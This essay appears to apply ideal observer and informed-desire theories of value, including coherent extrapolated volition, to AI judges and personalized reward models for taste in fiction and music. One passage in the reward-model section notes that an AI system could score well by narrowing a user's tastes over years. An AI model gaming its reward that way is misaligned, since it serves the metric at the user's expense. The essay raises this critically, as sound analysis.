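In an exchange with Firth published in 1955, Brandt argued that two observers could meet all of Firth's conditions and still react differently to the same act. This seems quite possible, since two normal people can have different temperaments and upbringings, and giving them both all the facts wouldn't obviously remove those differences.

Firth's wording partly addresses disagreement between ideal observers. An act is right only if every ideal observer would approve of it, and wrong only if every ideal observer would disapprove. If one approves and another disapproves, the act is neither. Two people who make opposite moral claims can therefore never both be right, but sometimes both are mistaken.

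Brandt preferred a relativistic version of the theory, on which the truth of a moral claim can depend on who makes it. This allows observers to disagree, but makes it harder to explain why two people who argue about an act are contradicting each other. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's original version on this point. If both speakers are talking about the same observers, one is denying what the other asserts.

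Firth's answer has an odd result for taste. If one ideal observer prefers the operator story and another prefers the fault log, then neither story is better, so both of the AI judges that disagreed about them are wrong. The stories aren't equally good either, since that would require every ideal observer to be indifferent between them. A reward model can't represent this result, because its scores for the two stories must be equal or unequal, and either would be a mistake.

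### What "normal" brings in

The first five features mostly remove sources of error, but they don't determine what the observer likes. In 1956 the philosopher Richard Henson objected that he saw no reason to expect such an observer to prefer people's happiness to their unhappiness. An observer could know every fact about suffering, imagine all of it vividly, favor nobody, and still not mind it.

The sixth feature is supposed to prevent this, because normal people do mind. But Campbell points out that "normal" is awkward to rely on. If it means statistically typical, sadists would be normal after a disaster that killed everyone else. If we define it by people as they are today, the standard depends on how people happen to be, and it remains unclear why typical reactions deserve any authority. If we exclude sadists because their reactions are bad, we are using a moral standard that the observer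 was supposed to provide.

Firth considered giving the observer love and compassion but decided against it. He thought these virtues help a person judge well only because they tend to come with knowledge and disinterestedness, which the observer already has. Campbell disagrees and gives the observer benevolence, an impartial concern for everyone's welfare. This answers Henson, but only by building the concern for happiness into the observer from the start.

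Calling the observer "normal" is even less helpful for taste. Most people agree that agony is bad, but they agree much less about understatement in short fiction. If "normal" means typical, the observer is a very well-informed reader with ordinary taste, and if it means having good taste, we still have to define good taste.

An LLM judge instructed to be impartial has the same gap, and its training fills it.

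### Rigging the election

In 1971 the philosopher Jonathan Harrison accused ideal observer theorists of "rigging the election". He argued that we want the observer to be consistent and impartial because we already approve of those traits, and that if it disapproved of something we liked, we would redefine it until it agreed with us. David Enoch has since made a related complaint about idealization in general.

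Firth's method gives him a partial defense. He started from the reasons people already give for distrusting moral judges, themselves included. For example, people sometimes decline to judge a case because they can't imagine what it was like for those involved. Someone can accept that as a good reason without knowing how the case will be decided. Firth's refusal to add compassion to the ideal observer's traits also counts in his favor, since including it would have made the answers he presumably wanted much easier to get.

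Campbell admits that he chose benevolence partly for its results. He says this is legitimate because he is proposing an improved concept of moral value rather than describing the existing one. A theorist has to start from some assumption, and a theory whose observer cared only about the number of blades of grass in Mongolia wouldn't be a theory of morality.

This seems reasonable for someone openly designing a standard, but it would be a poor defense for a developer who claimed to have discovered which story is better. Anyone can make the fault log win by adding a love of understatement to the judge's list of features. Requiring the judge to have read both stories to the end is different, because a fan of either story could agree to it in advance.

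### The observer reads a poem

Kawall notes that ideal observer accounts of aesthetic properties are quite common, and *Virtues, Ideal Observers, and the Foundations of Normativity* (2001) develops a single theory for ethics, knowledge and aesthetics. The simplest way to apply an ideal observer theory to poetry is to say that a poem is good if any ideal observer would take pleasure in it. The observer must then know every non-aesthetic fact. The number of lines in a poem is clearly a non-aesthetic fact, but it is less clear whether the fact that its last line is a cliché counts as one, because calling a line a cliché both describes and criticizes it.

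Knowledge helps a judge of poetry. A reader who doesn't know what a word meant in 1600 may miss a joke, and one who has never heard of a manual telephone exchange may miss the point of both phone-call stories. But an omniscient observer can't be surprised. The fault log works by letting readers slowly discover why the engineer keeps ringing the same number, which the observer would know before reading the first line.

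One reply is that good stories survive rereading, which Hume recommended. Many pleasures do survive it, but suspense does not. Another reply is that the observer can vividly imagine reading the log for the first time. It is then unclear whether the observer enjoys the story or only recognizes that a first-time reader would. Mere recognition would be like Mason's judgment of her dog's treats.

Imagination matters more in judgments of taste than it may in ethics. Campbell doubts that a benevolent observer needs extraordinary imagination. A friend of his hates beetroot and has perhaps never imagined enjoying it, but buys Campbell beetroot chips because he cares about him and knows he likes them. That is enough for choosing a present, but it wouldn't make the friend a judge of beetroot chips. A judge of a poem has to hear its rhythm and picture its images, not merely know that other people enjoy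 them.

An observer can still have too much imagination. In the operator story, the line goes dead halfway through the sister's sentence, and part of the effect comes from not hearing the rest. Someone who pictured every possible ending as vividly as the silence might lose that effect.

Disinterestedness mostly helps because it excludes the author's friends and rivals. It also excludes a mourner's need for something suitable for a funeral, which is appropriate only if the question is how good the story is. Consistency also helps, especially with judges that change their verdicts when the order of the stories is reversed. But a human reader who grows tired of a poem, and so judges it differently, may have learned something about it.

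Of the ideal observer's traits, dispassion is the most likely to make it unfit to judge poetry, because an observer who feels nothing at an elegy has no reaction for us to consult. Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, argues that even an ideal moral reaction has to come from a passionate being, partly because passion motivates action. A judge of taste needs feeling for a more direct reason. If a poem is good because it pleases the right judge, that judge must be able to feel pleasure.

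Firth seems to have had a narrower idea of dispassion in mind. He worried about emotions like jealousy and personal hatred, which are directed at particular individuals as such. Envy of the poet would be one of these. Sorrow for the old man on the telephone doesn't depend on his being that particular man, since a reader would presumably feel the same for anybody cut off from their sister in that way. If dispassion excludes only the first kind of emotion, the observer can still be moved by a story.

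### Kant's palace

In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant describes the pleasure behind a judgment of beauty as disinterested, meaning that it doesn't depend on wanting the object or caring whether it exists. In his example, a visitor asked whether a palace is beautiful might say that they dislike things made only to be stared at, that they prefer the cookshops of Paris, or that rulers shouldn't waste the people's labor on luxuries. Kant allows that all of this may be true, but it doesn't answer the question, which is whether merely contemplating the palace pleases the visitor.

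Firth's disinterested observer can't favor its own palace, but it could still approve of palaces in general because they are useful. Kant also excludes approval based on usefulness or morality, but he keeps the pleasure. Because that pleasure doesn't come from a private want, a visitor to the palace feels entitled to expect everyone else to share it.

Kant was more suspicious of emotion than of pleasure. He called taste barbaric if it needed charm and emotion to be satisfied. By that standard, a reader who loves the operator story because it makes them cry isn't making a pure judgment of taste. The standard seems too strict for fiction. Kant also thought readers have to judge for themselves. If a poem doesn't please someone, other people's praise can't make them find it beautiful, and an ideal observer's praise presumably couldn't either.

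### Knowledge without training

Firth's ideal observer differs from Hume's true judges, though it may sound like a perfected version of one. Hume's judges are real people who have trained for years, and it takes several of them to reach a joint verdict. The ideal observer is imaginary, can judge alone, and has no training beyond whatever comes with knowing everything.

That exception may matter little. A person could know every fact about a string quartet, including what each critic has said about it, and still not have learned to enjoy it. Practice changes what pleases people as well as what they notice. An observer with only normal sensibility might know everything about the fault log and still be bored by it, while an experienced editor who knows far less is delighted. If we add trained sensibility to the list, the observer is no longer "otherwise normal", and we have to decide which training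 it should have.

Hume's version is easier to use than Firth's, because people can look for true judges and ask them. It also allows blameless disagreement, which Firth's wording doesn't.

### An advisor modeled on the observer

Nobody can build an omniscient spectator, but *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes software that would bring people closer to one. Users would tell it what they care about, and it would gather the facts and recommend what to do. Someone committed to animal welfare could ask which eggs to buy, and someone who cares about the environment could ask which bin to put a cup in. Users who can't state their principles would answer questions about particular cases, and the software would work out rules from their answers. It could also rank options by how well they fit the user's principles.

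Giubilini and Savulescu compare their advisor with Firth's observer feature by feature. The advisor is dispassionate, gives the same advice whenever the principles and facts are the same, and is disinterested unless the user instructs it to favor someone. It isn't omniscient, because working software has to select the facts that are relevant to the user's principles. The user supplies the normal human part.

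The advisor differs most from Firth's observer in that its advice is conditional on the principles users hold, whereas the observer determines whether an act is right for everyone. Giubilini and Savulescu call this quasi-relativistic, and they cite Brandt's view that a relativistic version would keep most of what is attractive in Firth's analysis.

Calling the advisor an ideal observer seems too generous. In Firth's theory, the observer's reaction makes the act right. The advisor has a similar command of the facts but no reaction of its own, and its advice is correct when it follows from what the user put in. The user therefore sets the standard, and an egoist would receive well-informed advice on being selfish.

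To address this danger, Giubilini and Savulescu propose that experts install basic moral filters, so that the software never recommends killing or stealing, for example, even though this would make it unreliable in the rare cases where killing is justified. They also don't accept moral relativism. They start from the user's principles partly out of respect for autonomy, and they hope that surprising advice will lead people to reconsider. A convinced utilitarian told to give away half their income might decide to give a third, or that they aren't a utilitarian after all.

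Later writers have been more critical of artificial moral advisors. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports the objection that they assume stable, universal principles, although people's values keep changing. This applies only partly to Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor, which has no universal principles beyond its filters but does assume some stability, because it would record a user's answers and reuse them later. *AI Moral Enhancement* objects to treating an AI as a self-contained oracle because people mostly improve their moral views by talking to each other, which is close to what Hume thought about taste.

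An advisor on taste would face a further difficulty. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that software can do some of the work of emotions, such as drawing attention to what matters in a situation. They concede that it can't replace the feeling of approval, if accepting a moral judgment consists in having that feeling. For a judgment of taste, the feeling is most of what we want to know about. One of their examples is an app that finds a restaurant that is close, cheap and reasonably good. Software can look up the distance, the prices and whether the menu is vegetarian, but it has to rely on people who have eaten there to find out whether the food is good.

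## What a person would want if fully informed

Hume's ideal critics and Firth's observer judge on everyone's behalf. Other theories are based on what a particular person would want if they knew more. Philosophers designed these theories to explain what makes a person's life go better, not what is morally right or beautiful. They developed the idealized advisor, an imagined and better-informed version of the same person, to fix the failures of simpler theories.

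### From wants to informed wants

The simplest theory is that something is good for you if you want it. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, give the counterexample of someone who wants to drink from a glass of bleach because they think it holds water. The theory also misses good things that people don't want yet. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, supposes that he would love pineapple if he tasted it but has no desire to try any. Eating some could still be good for him.

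The obvious fix is to ask what the person would want if they knew the facts. The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered a version of this in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), in which a person's good is what they would now desire if they foresaw and fully imagined all the consequences of every option. He was responding to the problem that some conduct leads people to desire a lesser good more than a greater one. A person might get everything they want, yet live and die as a "contented pig" who could have been something better.

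Later writers said more about what being informed involves. As Muehlhauser and Williamson recount, John Rawls proposed in 1971 that a person's good is the plan they would choose if they had all the relevant facts and had carefully considered what carrying out each plan would be like. In 1979, Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts.

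*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) uses a choice between two films to explain why being fully informed takes more than knowing a list of facts. You could read and understand everything about both films and still not know how either would affect you until you had seen it. You also have to reason correctly about how to get what you want.

### Why the informed self gives advice

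But an informed self has different needs. Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that someone who wants to see a film benefits from looking up the times, whereas their fully informed self already knows them and doesn't want to look them up. Shemmer describes an uneducated laborer whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving theorems. That self's wish to work on a hard proof is a poor guide to what would be good for the laborer.

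Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids this problem by changing the question. He calls the actual person A and the informed version A+. A+ has complete and vivid knowledge of A and A's surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and no faults in working out how to achieve his ends. We don't ask A+ what he wants for himself. We ask what he would want himself to want if he were in A's place. In short:

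X is good for A if A's fully informed, error-free counterpart would want A to want X.

A+ has no use for film times, but he would want A to want to look them up. Railton makes the same point about knowledge in general. A+ can't want more of it for himself because he already has it all, but he may well want A to seek it.

Railton's main example is Lonnie, who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but can't tell from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids, and what will happen if Lonnie doesn't drink any. He would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, or at least to act as though he did. Another traveler, Tad, has the same illness but happens to want clear liquids, so he drinks them and recovers. Railton argues that a person's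 good is a real fact because it helps to explain such differences, whatever Lonnie and Tad believe.

Railton thinks clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts such as his dehydration, his tastes, the new tastes he could acquire and the drinks available. Lonnie-Plus wants clear liquids for Lonnie because of these facts, but his wanting them doesn't make them good. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. An ideally informed person might put the chance of some event at one fifth because the laws of physics make it one fifth, but that person's opinion doesn't affect the uranium. Lonnie-Plus still has a role in the theory, since Lonnie's dehydration counts in favor of water only because an informed Lonnie would care about it.

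### Wanting to want

The philosopher David Lewis also relied on wants about wants. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), he proposed that something is a value if we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value it. Nolan explains in *What Would Lewis Do?* (2021) that Lewis took valuing something to be desiring to desire it. Someone who is still scrolling through videos at two in the morning, and wishes they didn't want to, desires the videos but doesn't value them.

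Lewis's ideal conditions are also less demanding than Railton's. Sobel notes that Lewis requires perfectly accurate imagination but not knowledge of every truth, presumably because many truths don't help anyone imagine what an option would be like. This suits taste fairly well, because a reader deciding whether to value a novel needs to grasp what reading it is like but doesn't need to know where it was printed.

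Lewis called his theory subjective because it analyzes value in terms of our attitudes. But he denied that whatever we think about value is true, because we can be wrong about what we would value under ideal conditions. He thought his theory didn't quite imply that different things would have been valuable if human beings had been differently disposed, but that it came "too close for comfort".

### Good for whom?

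Unlike Firth, Railton expects answers to vary because people and their circumstances differ, though he expects similar people in similar situations to have similar interests. The word "we" in Lewis's theory leaves room for variation. According to Nolan, who "we" are depends on how widely people share the relevant dispositions, and in the extreme case someone who calls a thing valuable may be speaking only for himself.

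So one AI judge can be right to pick the operator story for the mourner, and another can be right to pick the fault log for the editor. But the mourner and the editor could each be mistaken about their own taste, as Lonnie was about the milk.

Using Railton's theory as a standard of taste extends it beyond what he intended. *Facts and Values*, from the same year, sets aesthetic value aside. In *Moral Realism* he accepts that some people may have informed interests in philistine things. He would rather say those things lack aesthetic value than deny they could be good for anyone. If A+ wants A to read airport thrillers, then thrillers are good for A, but that doesn't make them good literature. A developer can use Railton's standard to decide what to give a particular reader, but not to decide which of two stories is better.

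### The abandoned novel

One bite is enough to find out whether you like pineapple. Sobel also gives the example of butter pecan ice cream, which suits him if he would like it once he tried it, even if he doesn't want it now. He thinks this is why we can ask locals which restaurants are good without feeling that they are imposing a taste foreign to our own.

Suppose Ruth gives up on William Faulkner's *The Sound and the Fury* after thirty pages. Its first narrator has little sense of time, and the story keeps jumping between years with hardly any warning. Ruth finds this tedious, but she would love the book if she finished it.

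Ruth now wants to stop reading the novel. If she had finished it, she might want to reread it or try another by Faulkner, but she couldn't want to read this one for the first time, just as the informed filmgoer doesn't want to look up the film times. It is more useful to ask, as Railton does, what a fully informed Ruth would want the actual Ruth to want. Knowing how the book would affect her and how tired she is in the evenings, the informed Ruth might want her to want to continue, perhaps with a page of notes about the characters. If Ruth has a newborn and would only give up again on page fifty, the informed Ruth might want her to want something shorter.

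Shemmer describes a case with the opposite result. The informed self has tasted many good wines and developed a fine palate, so it wants expensive wine for itself. But it knows that the actual person, whose palate is less refined, would get too little pleasure from the wine to justify the price. The wine and the novel differ in whether the person could acquire the taste, and how hard that would be. Railton counts a person's ability to acquire new tastes among the facts that determine their interests.

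Even so, his definition doesn't specify how many dull evenings a lasting love of Faulkner is worth. Shemmer objects that an advisor who weighs the pleasure against the dull evenings is already using an idea of well-being, which the theory was supposed to explain. This seems a serious problem for a definition of what is good for Ruth, but it is less serious for a friend who only wants to recommend a book.

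### What a personalized reward model would have to predict

A personalized reward model predicts a particular user's choices rather than those of a pool of annotators. Clicks are the easiest data to collect. Suppose an app repeatedly offers Ruth a thriller and the Faulkner, and she opens the thriller nine times out of ten. A Bradley–Terry model trained on those clicks would give the thriller a reward higher by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20.

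Suppose also that Ruth would pick the Faulkner 80% of the time if she had read both books carefully. A model of those verdicts would give the Faulkner a lead of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The two models' score gaps differ by 3.58 points, and more clicks wouldn't reduce that difference. They would only make the estimate of 2.20 more precise. To apply an informed-desire standard, the model has to predict which book Ruth would pick once she knows both, rather than her next click.

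These verdicts are harder to collect, because people mostly don't finish books they dislike. If 100 people start the novel, 20 finish it and 18 of those love it, 90% of the finishers love it. But the share of all 100 who would love it if they finished could be from 18% to 98%, depending on the 80 who stopped. A developer could narrow the range by paying a random sample to keep reading, although some of them might praise a long book partly because they had got through it.

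Ruth doesn't have to read everything herself. The model could rely on people who have finished the book and who tend to respond as she does after reading, much as Sobel's traveler relies on the locals. Similar click histories don't establish this likeness. Two people who both abandon Faulkner on page thirty have the same click history, though one might have come to love the book and the other might have hated it to the end.

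A later verdict isn't always better informed. If an app offers Ruth nothing but thrillers for five years, she may sincerely come to want nothing else. A reward model could predict that later verdict perfectly, and an AI system trained on its scores could do well by narrowing her taste. The verdict therefore has to be the one Ruth would give if she also knew the alternatives.

Finally, the model needs information about the reader's present situation, such as the funeral the mourner is attending on Friday. It should predict which of the two stories the mourner, looking back and knowing both, would have wanted that week.

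### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a similar standard for AI systems far more capable than people. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is box A but his "volition" is box B, because Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.

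The full proposal applies this to everyone at once. It asks what humanity would wish for under several changes:

- If we "knew more", we would correct mistakes like Fred's.
- If we "thought faster", we would find better plans. Someone who wants to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a much simpler way after another week's thought.
- If we were more like the people we wish we were, some of our desires would lose their force. Fred wants to murder Steve out of hatred, but he believes hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to outgrow his own. Yudkowsky wouldn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition.
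- If we "had grown up farther together", we would have influenced each other. Yudkowsky doesn't want to know what each person would become alone in a padded cell.

Fred's wish to be free of hatred is much like Lewis's desire to desire. Yudkowsky likewise observes that we may want things we don't want to want.

The word "coherent" describes when the AI should act. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes Yudkowsky explaining that people's extrapolated wishes needn't be coherent, but the AI should act only on the parts that are. The majority wouldn't always prevail, because a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused one among 60%.

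Yudkowsky also wants the AI to be more cautious as predictions about people get worse. He calls unpredictability "spread", self-contradiction "muddle", and the difficulty of explaining an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now "distance". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will place huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

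The collective version would probably do little about taste. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives an example in which nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips but not agree on pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with the toppings. The choice between the operator story and the fault log looks more like a choice of topping. An AI following Yudkowsky's proposal might stop anyone from destroying either story, but it would have no reason to make everybody read one of them.

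An assistant that recommends stories needs something closer to what Muehlhauser and Williamson call Personal CEV (coherent extrapolated volition), which extrapolates one person's wishes. They argue that the collective version may require solving at least part of the personal one.

Distance matters for individuals too. Fred would readily agree to take box B once somebody explained. Ruth might need weeks of reading before her love of Faulkner made sense to her, which Yudkowsky would call medium distance. He advises people not to act on a friend's behalf beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because we predict each other badly and are too eager to interfere for other people's own good. He thinks different precautions apply to a powerful AI, but a reading assistant could easily follow the rule for friends by recommending the novel, explaining why, and accepting Ruth's answer.

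### Defining value and estimating it

Railton's theory and Personal CEV describe similar imaginary people, but Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that they have different purposes. Philosophers such as Railton try to define what makes something good for a person, so their theories have to give plausible answers in every case. Personal CEV is a method an AI could use to find out what is good for a person, accurately enough to help decide what kind of superintelligence to create. It can make some mistakes and still be useful, just as a thermometer is useful to a doctor even though some infections cause no fever.

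An objection can therefore refute the definition but be only a minor problem for the estimate. Shemmer's objection about the advisor who weighs pleasure against price is probably of this kind. Some of the doubts about whether anyone could be fully informed may be too.

But an estimate has to be of something. One commenter on Muehlhauser and Williamson's post compares the problem to programming a computer to play chess. The programmer needs a definition of winning that the computer can check, not just an instruction to make good moves and a description of good moves as wise and well informed. With that definition, the program can approximate the best move by searching some of the possible continuations, even though it can't search them all.

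The commenter outlines a comparable procedure for people. The AI builds a model that predicts a person's decisions and separates the person's ultimate values from their beliefs about the world. It then replaces those beliefs with its own more accurate ones and runs the model again. This changes the model's prediction for the thirsty person from drinking the bleach to asking for water.

This works for the bleach because the person's only error is a false belief. Ruth's case is harder because correcting any false beliefs she has about Faulkner may not make her enjoy page thirty. Even if she believed a friend who said she would love the book, the page might still bore her. Reading the whole novel would change what pleases her, so the AI would have to predict that change as well.

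Yudkowsky also doesn't separate defining from estimating as clearly as this contrast suggests. Arbital describes a companion theory of ethics in which asking what is right means asking what an idealized version of oneself would want after learning all the facts, considering all the arguments, and gaining perfect self-knowledge and self-control. Someone who accepts that theory is using extrapolated volition as a definition of what is right. If that definition is wrong, an AI could estimate extrapolated volition very accurately and still give bad advice.

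### Idealizing and extrapolating

Muehlhauser and Williamson also distinguish two ways of imagining a better-informed person, although they often use "ideal" for both. Idealizing someone means giving them certain perfect features, such as knowing every truth of logic or thinking infinitely fast, without having to say how they got them. Extrapolating someone means working out what they would be like after particular changes or experiences, which needn't make them perfect. Yudkowsky's proposal uses extrapolation.

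Suppose a reader named Ruth has an idealized version who knows everything about *The Sound and the Fury* and never misreads a sentence. An extrapolated version might be the person Ruth would become by October if she spent the summer reading the book with notes and a friend to argue with. We can test a prediction about the extrapolated Ruth by lending her the book and asking her opinion in October, but we can't test one about the idealized Ruth this way because there is no such person to ask.

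However, extrapolating what Ruth would want requires someone to choose which experiences to imagine her having. She might want one thing for her present self after a summer of reading Faulkner, another after a writing course, and something else after reading two hundred short stories. All three versions of Ruth have more experience than she has now, and the instruction to extrapolate doesn't specify which version's preferences to use.

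## Whether a fully informed judge is possible

Ruth's three possible selves are all better informed than she is, but they would give her different advice. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) calls it "unworkable" to base a person's good on what they would want if they knew everything relevant, partly because of this kind of disagreement. His four objections are about whole lives, but each has a counterpart in matters of taste.

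### Too many voices

People's outlooks change as they age, so the advice depends on which self we idealize. Hume's reader, who prefers Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, would have three equally well-informed advisors, each with a different favorite. Hume could call these preferences innocent without choosing among them. But if we define what is good for the reader by what the advisor wants, we have to specify which advisor we mean.

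Choosing one age seems arbitrary. Even choosing the reader's last year, because it follows the most experience, may not give a single answer, since a reader of fifty has many possible last years and they may disagree. Combining the advisors' views requires a way to weigh them against each other. Hume's example suggests that the advisors wouldn't all agree even if they knew everything, and anyone who claims they would needs an argument. The reader of twenty prefers Ovid because of a young person's temperament, and learning facts about Tacitus wouldn't necessarily change that preference.

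### Two orders of learning

Sobel's next two objections rest on the claims that some lives can be judged only by someone who has lived them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. For example, if an advisor lived several possible lives one after another, and each included 1963, the news of President Kennedy's assassination would shock the advisor only the first time.

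The same effect occurs in music on a smaller scale. Suppose Helen, who knows little about music, spends a year learning to listen to string quartets and a year learning to listen to Balinese gamelan, an orchestra made up mostly of gongs and metal-keyed instruments. From quartets she learns to follow harmony and to hear a slightly off note as a mistake. But Balinese tuners deliberately set pairs of instruments slightly apart in pitch so the sound shimmers. Gamelan may therefore sound out of tune to Helen if she studies quartets first. If she starts with gamelan, she learns to love the shimmer and the fast interlocking parts, and quartets later seem a little bare.

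Here are some invented scores out of ten for how much she enjoys each kind of music once she has studied it.

| | Quartets | Gamelan | Helen prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartets first | 7 | 4 | Quartets |
| Gamelan first | 6 | 8 | Gamelan |
| Average of the two orders | 6.5 | 6 | Quartets |
| Each studied with no memory of the other | 7 | 8 | Gamelan |

Helen studies the same music for the same time in either order, but the order determines which music she ranks higher. Teaching her more facts about quartets and gamelan wouldn't obviously change this, because she already knows every fact she would have learned in the other order.

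The last two rows are both attempts to cancel out the effect of order, and they also disagree. Averaging favors quartets, because gamelan suffers more from coming second, while judging with fresh ears favors gamelan. Either method could seem fair, and we can't use Helen's reactions to choose between them, since they produced both results.

The philosopher J. David Velleman had made a similar point about knowledge in general in 1988. A person would have to change a great deal to know everything, and many different changes would make that possible. Each might leave the person wanting different things, so there may be no answer to the question of what they would want if they knew everything.

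### Forgetting in between

Sobel thinks the most plausible way for an advisor to get all the necessary experience is to live every life in turn, forget each one before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Forgetting keeps earlier lives from affecting how the advisor experiences later ones. Helen would get the scores in the last row this way.

His second objection is that suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it. When Helen recovers her memories, she has to look back on both years with the ear she has then. If it is closer to her quartet ear, she will remember having loved gamelan, but the remembered music will sound out of tune. She could still trust her record of having given it an 8, but she would then be judging gamelan the way Mason judges liver treats, with her former self in place of the dog.

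The record might be enough if we only want to know which music Helen enjoyed more. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* supports something like this. It holds that only how you feel about a life while you are leading it counts, not how you would have felt about it if you had never led it. It also recommends giving up the idea that your preference between two lives determines which is better for you, in which case Helen's preference on waking would not matter.

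But this works only if the two scores are on the same scale. A 7 from an ear trained on quartets and an 8 from an ear trained on gamelan may be no easier to compare than scores from two separately trained reward models. Helen could check by using the same trained ear to judge both kinds of music, but she would again have to decide which ear to use.

The third objection is that the process might drive the advisor insane. We could require the advisor to stay sane, but Sobel worries that anyone who could stay sane through thousands of lives might be too unlike Helen to speak for her. This objection seems weaker for taste, because someone could compare two kinds of music in two years, without living thousands of lives.

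### Does more information improve what we want?

Even a sane advisor might want worse things after learning more. The philosopher Don Loeb argued in 1995 that repeating an experience can affect someone's reactions, for example by making them bored, bitter or indifferent. After hearing a quartet five hundred times, Helen may know every note and no longer want to hear it. Her boredom is then a result of the repetition, and is very weak evidence about whether she should go to a concert on Saturday.

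Erasing Helen's memory before each hearing would prevent boredom and the other effects of repetition, but it would also erase her training, and every hearing would be the hurried first one that Hume distrusted. Erasing only some of her memories might be best, but we would need to decide which ones, and we couldn't decide that from information alone, however much we had.

Loeb also doubted that the advisor's wishes would be relevant. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) quotes his remark that a fully informed counterpart would be so different from the actual person that it is hard to see how the counterpart's motivations, even those concerning the actual person, could matter to that person's good. Railton asks what the advisor wants for the actual person rather than for itself, but this doesn't resolve Loeb's doubt, because an advisor transformed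 by everything it knows may also have unfamiliar ideas about what to want for somebody else.

Yudkowsky's answer is to judge a possible future by the person's present values. He points out that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea. An AI that worked out what he wants should know this, but it shouldn't treat how strongly he would crave heroin as a reason to give it to him. It should judge that future by his present values, including his present views on acquiring new desires and having them satisfied.

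This is almost the reverse of the view in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, and it handles some cases of taste well. Ruth may not want an app to feed her thrillers for five years until she can enjoy nothing else, even though she would be content by then. She may also value becoming someone who can read Faulkner, although page thirty bores her.

It helps much less with Helen. Before she has studied either kind of music, she may want to broaden her taste in general, but she probably has no view about whether to do so with quartets or gamelan. A person's present values can rule out a clearly degrading future without favoring either of two good ones. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his answer mostly moves Sobel's problem to another step. The AI would still have to work out how much Helen's present self cares about her future selves' pleasures without simply adopting those selves' enthusiasm.

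### The advisor who looks down

Sobel's fourth objection is that an advisor who has experienced something close to perfection might decide that the ordinary person is so limited that they would be better off dead. People might feel the same way about their own future after an accident that caused severe mental damage. But they would be comparing that future with what they had lost, and the life could still be worth living.

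For taste, the equivalent is a connoisseur who can't see why anyone would drink ordinary wine. Suppose a beginner rates an evening without wine at 4 out of 10 and an evening with a cheap bottle at 6. The bottle is a gain of 2 for the beginner, but a loss of 3 for a connoisseur who is used to evenings rated 9. Psychologists find that a loss typically hurts about 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases, so the connoisseur could feel it as a loss of 6 to 7.5. The connoisseur can know everything about the cheap bottle, including the beginner's score, and still advise against it out of something like pity.

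Yudkowsky suspects that Sobel's objection comes from this habit of judging outcomes relative to one's current position. People's choices in such cases can be inconsistent, so to give coherent advice, an AI would first have to convert these relative judgments into judgments of the outcomes themselves. It would then compare the 6 with the 4 and recommend the wine. The AI would also keep an accurate model of the original person, so it wouldn't assume that the beginner reacts as the connoisseur would.

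That answer seems good for the wine, because the beginner can supply the 4 and the 6. But it assumes that someone can separate how good an outcome is from how it compares with what the person is used to. For some pleasures, the comparison may be part of the pleasure. The first good wine after years of bad ones, for example, is probably better because it is the first.

Others reply that an advisor with such a wonderful life would want to bring the ordinary person up to the same level, not to end their life. This is sometimes sensible advice, and it is roughly what Levinson's ideal critics offer. But reaching that level takes years, during which a beginner still needs advice on what to drink, and a person can lose favorites along the way, as Riggle's example of Oliver shows.

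### A parliament of selves

No one has to live every life if several versions of a person each live some of them. In one version of Personal CEV, inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI would simulate many versions of a person, starting from different ages and developing in different ways. It would appoint some of them to a parliament, where they would vote on what the person should do and trade with each other.

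Suppose Helen's parliament has two members. One learned quartets first and the other learned gamelan first, and they have to choose a concert series and an instrument for her to learn. They disagree on both, so each vote is tied. But if the quartet member cares more about the concerts and the gamelan member cares more about the lessons, they can trade votes. Helen then gets quartet tickets and lessons on a gamelan instrument.

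A parliament answers the objection about too many voices, because voting and trading produce one decision from many views. It also avoids both objections about amnesia, since no member has to live more than one life or recover memories of another. It doesn't clearly help with the advisor who looks down on the person being advised, because a parliament of connoisseurs could vote unanimously against cheap wine.

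It also has difficulties. No member has experienced all the alternatives, so each may misjudge those it missed or experienced late. Quartets sound bare to the gamelan member and gamelan sounds out of tune to the quartet member, yet both vote on both kinds of music. The members may also represent Helen poorly, since each might try to turn the actual Helen into someone like itself, whether or not that would be good for her.

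The result depends heavily on which members are included. If the AI simulates three Helens who learned quartets first and one who learned gamelan first, quartets will probably do well, just as a story's score depends on which annotators a developer hires. Choosing members at random may not help, especially if most of the possible paths would have driven the person mad. Three members who rank three kinds of music in rotated orders would also produce the same cycle as the three groups of readers who ranked the phone-call stories, unless the members can break it by trading.

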